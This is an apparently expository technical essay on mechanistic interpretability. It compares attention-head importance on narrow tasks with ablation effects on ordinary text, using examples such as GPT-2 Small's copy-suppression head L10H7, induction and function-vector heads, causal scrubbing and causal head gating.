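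An autoencoder feature may also suggest a role that doesn't appear in the ablation profile. If the role is missing because it is rare in the corpus, ablating the head on text chosen for that feature should still raise the loss. If the loss doesn't rise, the model may hardly use what the head writes there, or other components may compensate for the ablation. Conversely, a role is likely to appear in the ablation profile but not among the top ten features when several heads share it, as L12H0 and other heads probably do with copying.

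Disagreement between susceptibility and ablation is harder to interpret, because nobody has shown which better predicts what a head does at a given token. L10H7 would be a useful test because its function is well documented. Researchers could remove the shared pattern from the susceptibilities, then check whether the head suppresses a copy at the tokens where the remaining values are most extreme.

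## Profiles on ordinary text compared with importance on a task

Removing L10H7 from GPT-2 Small makes the model worse at predicting web text, even though the head lowers the score of the right name on the indirect object task. Judged by that task alone, the head would look like a defect. Many claims about which heads matter are based on a task metric, so it helps to know when such a metric can substitute for a profile on ordinary text.

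### How often a context occurs, and how much the head matters there

Suppose we sort every token of a corpus into kinds of context, with no token in two kinds. If kind c makes up a share f_c of the tokens, and ablating a head raises the loss there by m_c nats on average, then

mean effect = Σ_c f_c · m_c

A task metric measures something like m_c for one kind of context. It doesn't depend on f_c, because the experimenter decides how many prompts to write. An invented head shows what this can hide:

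| Kind of context | Share of tokens | Mean effect (nats) | Contribution (nats) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two names | 0.1% | 2 | 0.002 | 20% |
| Words the document has already used | 40% | 0.02 | 0.008 | 80% |
| Everything else | 59.9% | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Removing this head would badly damage the model's choice between names, since a 2-nat rise in loss divides the right name's probability by about 7. However, 80% of the head's benefit on the corpus comes from repeated words. Its effect there is a hundred times smaller, but those contexts are 400 times as common. The two kinds of context would contribute equally if name choices made up 0.4% of tokens.

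The top of a ranked list would mislead, as it did for the invented head that helps with web addresses, because the name choices would probably fill the first places.

Task metrics also often measure something different from loss. Suppose a head raises the logits of all names by 1, and the intact model gives the right name a probability of 0.6, the wrong name 0.1 and other words 0.3. Without the head, the right name's probability falls to 0.40 and the loss rises by 0.42 nats. The logit difference between the two names doesn't change, so a task metric based on that difference would give this head a score of zero.

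### Three ways to compare the two measures

One way to compare the two is to rank all the heads by their effect on the task and again by their effect on ordinary text, then compute the correlation between the rankings. This shows whether the heads that matter for the task are broadly important. The correlation can mislead because most heads have effects near zero on any one task, so their order is largely noise. It also depends on whether the rankings use signed effects. For example, L10H7 ranks near the bottom on the name task by signed effect but near the top by absolute effect.

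Another comparison measures how much of a single head's effect on text comes from the task. This requires a condition that a program can check, such as two names earlier in the sentence and a name as the next token. The task's share of the head's net effect is then f_c · m_c divided by the mean effect, which is 20% for the invented head.

Another comparison is to write down what the description drawn from text predicts for the task prompts, then run the prompts. This is the most demanding comparison because the prediction can fail. A description based on a task can likewise be tested on text.

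Profiling a head on ordinary text and measuring its importance on a task can give different results. A description of a head may perfectly predict its behaviour on a task even if that task accounts for almost none of the head's effect on ordinary text.

### Why L10H7 is wrong on two tasks and useful on text

The description of L10H7 from web text correctly predicts its effect on the name task. The head suppresses words that earlier layers are about to copy. In the name task, the right answer is always a name from earlier in the prompt, and heads in layer 9 have already promoted it. L10H7 should therefore lower that name's score, and it does, though not by enough to change the model's top prediction.

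In both settings, the head suppresses the token the model is likely to copy. This helps on average on web text, where that token is often wrong, but can only hurt in the name task, where it is always right.

The same reasoning applies to repeated random tokens, the standard test for induction heads. Once the sequence starts to repeat, the correct next token is always a copy of an earlier one, so a copy-suppressing head should lower its score. McDougall and colleagues scored the heads of several models on this task and the name task. In GPT-2 Small, L10H7 suppressed the right answer more than any other head on both. Random tokens have nothing to do with names or grammar, so this is good evidence that the head's behaviour on the name task is not specific to names.

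Across models, the two scores were strongly correlated among heads that suppressed the right answer on both tasks. This excludes heads that suppressed on one task and copied on the other, which would have been evidence against the explanation. The correlation therefore shows that, among the included heads, those that suppress more strongly on one task tend to do so on the other. It doesn't show how often a head that suppresses on one task also suppresses on the other.

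McDougall and colleagues also tested why L10H7 attends to the right name rather than the wrong one. They split the difference between the two attention scores into contributions from earlier components. On the query side, most of the difference came from L9H6 and L9H9, two of the heads that copy the right name, as the description predicts. But within each of these contributions, the part along the right name's unembedding direction was slightly smaller than the rest, so the predicted word accounts for only about half of what the two heads contribute.

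### When the task is one role among several, or one case of a broader role

Researchers had studied two heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 on narrow tasks before Luger and colleagues looked at them on general text. The first is an early head that measures line width by counting the characters since the last line break. In the dataset examples, it also attends from the second piece of a split year to the first. The tokenizer splits years from 1000 to 1999 in two, so in "1776" the head attends from "776" to "1". It does the same in long words, attending from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

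These three behaviours cover all but a few of the examples Luger and colleagues saw. Studying the head on line breaks alone would not lead anyone to expect the other two. Split words are probably much more common in most text than lines of fixed width, so they could account for more of the head's overall effect even if each one matters less. The published results don't include ablation effects, so we can't check this.

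The second head, in a middle layer, helps answer multiple-choice questions. Earlier work found that it matches a signal for "about to give the answer" with a signal for "correct answer", then copies the answer's label. None of the top examples from general text is a multiple-choice question. Luger and colleagues don't find this surprising, since such questions are rare in the data and a model is unlikely to have a head that handles only them.

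The top examples are hard to interpret from the tokens alone, but the features behind them follow a pattern. When the model is about to produce content that matches something it has marked as relevant, the head attends to the marked content and copies it. One example is a sentiment classification, and another is a dialogue between two speakers. Different features are active in each case, and the query feature for multiple-choice questions never occurs together with the key feature for sentiment. This could mean that the head has many separate roles that look alike.

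To distinguish these possibilities, Luger and colleagues passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights and looked for other features that ended up nearby. They found features for other kinds of relevant content. These features are nearly unrelated in the residual stream, but the head's weights bring them close together, which suggests that the head treats them alike. For the line-width head, the features most strongly linked to a feature for years were all about years.

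Luger and colleagues therefore think the answer-selection head probably has a single role, but they aren't fully convinced. They examined only a handful of examples and don't yet have a description precise enough to test on all of them.

Studying the multiple-choice task gave a roughly correct account of one head's mechanism, but studying the line-width task revealed only one of the other head's three roles. Both results would have seemed equally complete before anyone examined the heads on general text.

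### Induction heads and function-vector heads

The same problem arises with groups of heads. A model can often learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. For instance, the prompt might list ten countries with their capitals, followed by an eleventh country. Researchers have proposed two kinds of heads to explain this. Induction heads could copy patterns from the examples, and function-vector heads could carry a compact representation of the task.

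Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored each head for induction by its attention on repeated random tokens. For the function-vector score, they averaged the head's output over correct prompts for a task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, which makes the task hard to infer, and measured how much inserting the average output helped the model recover the right answer.

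The heads with the highest induction scores were mostly not those with the highest function-vector scores. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% by each score had no heads in common, and in the other five the overlap was between 5% and 15%. Yet in most models, the top function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Yin and Steinhardt avoided relying on a correlation over all heads because so many score low on both measures. Their approach would also suit a comparison between a task and ordinary text. One would measure the overlap between the top heads on each list, then see where the top heads of one list rank in the other.

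They then mean-ablated the top heads of each kind and measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with 100 prompts per task. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads, especially in larger models. Removing induction heads still lowered accuracy more than removing random heads, but this seems to be because some of them also scored high as function-vector heads. When the researchers kept the top 2% of function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with over a billion parameters lowered accuracy about as little as removing random ones.

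The result changed on 10,000 passages from the Pile, measured with Olsson and colleagues' score, which is the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this difference more than removing function-vector heads, although the gap between the two effects narrowed in larger models.

It would be easy to conclude that function-vector heads matter for tasks and induction heads matter for text. But a difference between two losses is not the same as the loss on text, as two invented ablations show:

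| Heads removed | Rise in loss at token 50 | Rise in loss at token 500 | Fall in the difference | Average rise at the two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function-vector heads | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| Induction heads | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.125 |

Removing the induction heads changes the difference much more, even though removing the function-vector heads damages the predictions more than twice as much.

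*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* suggests that something like this happens in practice. It compares an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model with one grown by duplicating layers during training and one that applies the same block of layers twice. In all three, removing function-vector heads damaged few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while the loss difference was damaged more by removing induction heads, as Yin and Steinhardt had found.

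The experimenters also measured the loss at each position in web text after removing 9% of heads. In the conventional model, function-vector heads remained more important than induction heads even late in the 4,096-token passages. Induction heads eventually became more important only in the other two models. In a conventional model, function-vector heads may therefore matter more than induction heads on ordinary text as well as on few-shot tasks.

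This is somewhat puzzling, because web pages rarely contain ten worked examples followed by a question. Perhaps these heads pick up a document's format or subject the same way they pick up a task. Neither study ranks individual tokens by the effect of removing the heads, which would show where the damage occurs.

### The text cost of removing induction

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) measured the same ablations on an artificial task and on text. Wang used the weights of GPT-2 Small to estimate which components can read one another's output, then grouped the model's heads by these links. One group of 30 heads contains five heads with strong induction behaviour and two of the three main name-copying heads.

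The task metric is the induction gain. Each prompt contains 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat, and the gain is the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the second. For the intact model it is 12.40 nats. Wang mean-ablated different parts of the group and also measured the rise in loss on a sample of about 8,000 tokens from the Pile:

| Heads removed | Number of heads | Induction gain destroyed | Rise in text loss (nats) |
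|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.09 |
| Previous-token head L4H11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.03 |
| The other heads in the group | 24 | 13.5% | 0.21 |
| Everything except the induction heads | 25 | 72.9% | 0.31 |
| The whole group | 30 | 94.7% | 0.51 |

The five induction heads account for over four times as much of the gain as the 24 other heads, but removing them raises the loss on text by less than half as much. Per head, removing an induction head still raises the loss on text about twice as much, by 0.018 nats compared with 0.009. The induction heads are therefore important in both settings, but their lead over the other heads is much larger on the task.

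Much of the difference comes from how often the heads help. Removing the five heads raised the loss on the repeated block by 7.44 nats, from 0.21 to 7.65. On ordinary text, removing them raised the loss by 0.09 nats, which 1.2% of tokens could account for if the loss on each rose by 7.44 nats. The real share is probably larger, because repeated phrases in ordinary text are partly predictable without copying, so the heads help less with each one.

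A head's importance on a task can also depend on which other heads remain. In the table, removing L4H11 alone destroys 1.9% of the gain and removing the 24 other heads destroys 13.5%, but removing all 25 destroys 72.9%, so L4H11 and the other 24 probably compensate for each other's loss. The 13.5% is not remarkable by itself, since removing one of the five random sets of 24 heads that Wang tried destroyed 36.1%.

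In larger models, the strongest induction heads can seem unimportant when only a few are removed. Removing the top five eliminated only 4.7% of the gain in GPT-2 Medium and 3.6% in GPT-2 Large, but removing the whole group around them in GPT-2 Medium eliminated 93.4%. Measuring task performance after removing a few heads at a time would therefore miss most of the mechanism.

Wang measured the gain on random blocks and the text loss on the Pile, and took the replacement averages for each measurement from the same kind of text. The results don't include the increase in text loss from removing random sets of heads, so we can't tell how much of the 0.51 nats is specific to this group.

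### Testing the induction description on natural text

Olsson and colleagues argue that induction heads do more than copy repeated sequences. Causal scrubbing can test how well the copying description fits their behavior on natural text. It applies resample ablation to every activation that the description treats as irrelevant. If the description is complete, the loss should stay the same.

Researchers applied this test to two induction heads in a small model with two attention layers and no MLPs. They used OpenWebText but kept only predictions that follow certain tokens. For each of these tokens, copying whatever followed its earlier occurrences had to predict the next token better, on average, than word-pair frequencies alone. They didn't check whether copying gave the right answer for each individual prediction.

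On these predictions, the intact model had a loss of 0.160. When the induction heads received a different text, the loss was 0.213. The share of the heads' benefit that a description recovers is therefore

share recovered = (0.213 − loss under the description) / 0.053

In the textbook description, the query depends only on the current token, the key only on the token before the attended one, and the value (what the head copies) only on the attended token. The researchers tested these claims one at a time and together, then gradually allowed the heads to use more information:

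| What the description allows | Query | Key | Value | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook description | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also the typical attention of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also first-layer heads that gather copies of the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The textbook description is nearly right about what the heads copy, but much less accurate about what determines where they attend. On random tokens, one matching token is usually enough to find the earlier occurrence. In natural text, common words occur many times, so matching the preceding words too helps. The improvement from including the last three tokens suggests that these heads match several tokens, much like L5H1 in GPT-2 Small, which needs at least two matching tokens.

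A last refinement, covering places such as quotation marks where the previous-token head attends differently, raised the combined figure to 89%. These figures are for tokens chosen because induction helps there, and the descriptions recovered less of the loss over all tokens. The heads probably also do other things that a test on these tokens would largely miss. Still, 35% is low for a description that looks almost complete on repeated random tokens.

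### What task metrics do better

A corpus average can miss a rare ability. Suppose a head lowers the loss by 3 nats in a kind of context that makes up one token in 100,000. That adds 0.00003 nats to its mean effect. If its effects on other tokens have a standard deviation of 0.1 nats, the standard error of the mean over a million tokens is 0.0001 nats, more than three times that contribution.

A ranked list does better, because the ten tokens in that sample would probably appear near the top. But an ability a user cares about might not appear in the sample, or might appear only in a different format. In that case, someone has to write prompts for it.

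Controlled changes to a prompt can also reveal limits that are hard to see in examples. Luger and colleagues tried different years in the same prompt and found that the line-width head attends strongly only for years up to 1986. It had seemed to handle all years from 1000 to 1999, and the feature attributions had supported this.

A task also defines what counts as success. Loss on ordinary text penalises a model for predicting "big" where the writer chose "large", and much of a head's measured importance can come from such choices. For judging whether a model solves equations, an answer key is more relevant than how well the model predicts the wording of a web page.

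*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that keeps these advantages without requiring templates. It works with any set of prompts and target texts, including multi-step worked solutions. The method multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1. Training adjusts all the gates together to make the target text more likely, while the model's own weights stay fixed.

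A gate near 1 could mean that the head helps, or simply that nothing pushed the gate down. Nam and colleagues therefore fit the gates twice from the same starting point, once with a slight push towards 1 (G⁺) and once with a slight push towards 0 (G⁻). Only heads that don't matter should follow the push both times. The two values give three scores, illustrated here with invented gates:

| Head | G⁺ | G⁻ | Facilitating: G⁻ | Interfering: 1 − G⁺ | Irrelevant: G⁺ · (1 − G⁻) |
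|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps with the task | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Hurts the task | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Makes no difference | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.93 |

In four Llama 3 models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, 52.6% of heads had a facilitating score of at least 0.5 for mathematics, compared with 27.4% for commonsense questions and 25.6% for syntax. So a head's label depends on the task, and a head that makes no difference to syntax may still help with mathematics.

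The labels also vary with the random seed. Nam and colleagues repeated each fit with ten seeds, and 84.0% of heads counted as facilitating or interfering in at least one of them. For syntax, at most 1.5% of heads in any model were facilitating in all ten, compared with between 18.3% and 38.3% for mathematics. They attribute this to a model having several overlapping sets of heads that can each do the task, with the seed affecting which set the gates preserve. A single fit therefore finds heads that are enough for the task, but many of them may be replaceable.

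Closing a gate completely is the same as zero ablation, so some heads may count as facilitating only because later layers depend on their constant output. The label "interfering" also applies only to the task used to fit the gates. Gates fitted to the name task would probably shut off L10H7, but removing that head permanently would make the model worse at predicting web text. Since the method needs only next-token loss, researchers could fit a second set of gates on web text to check whether a head is useful there before removing it.
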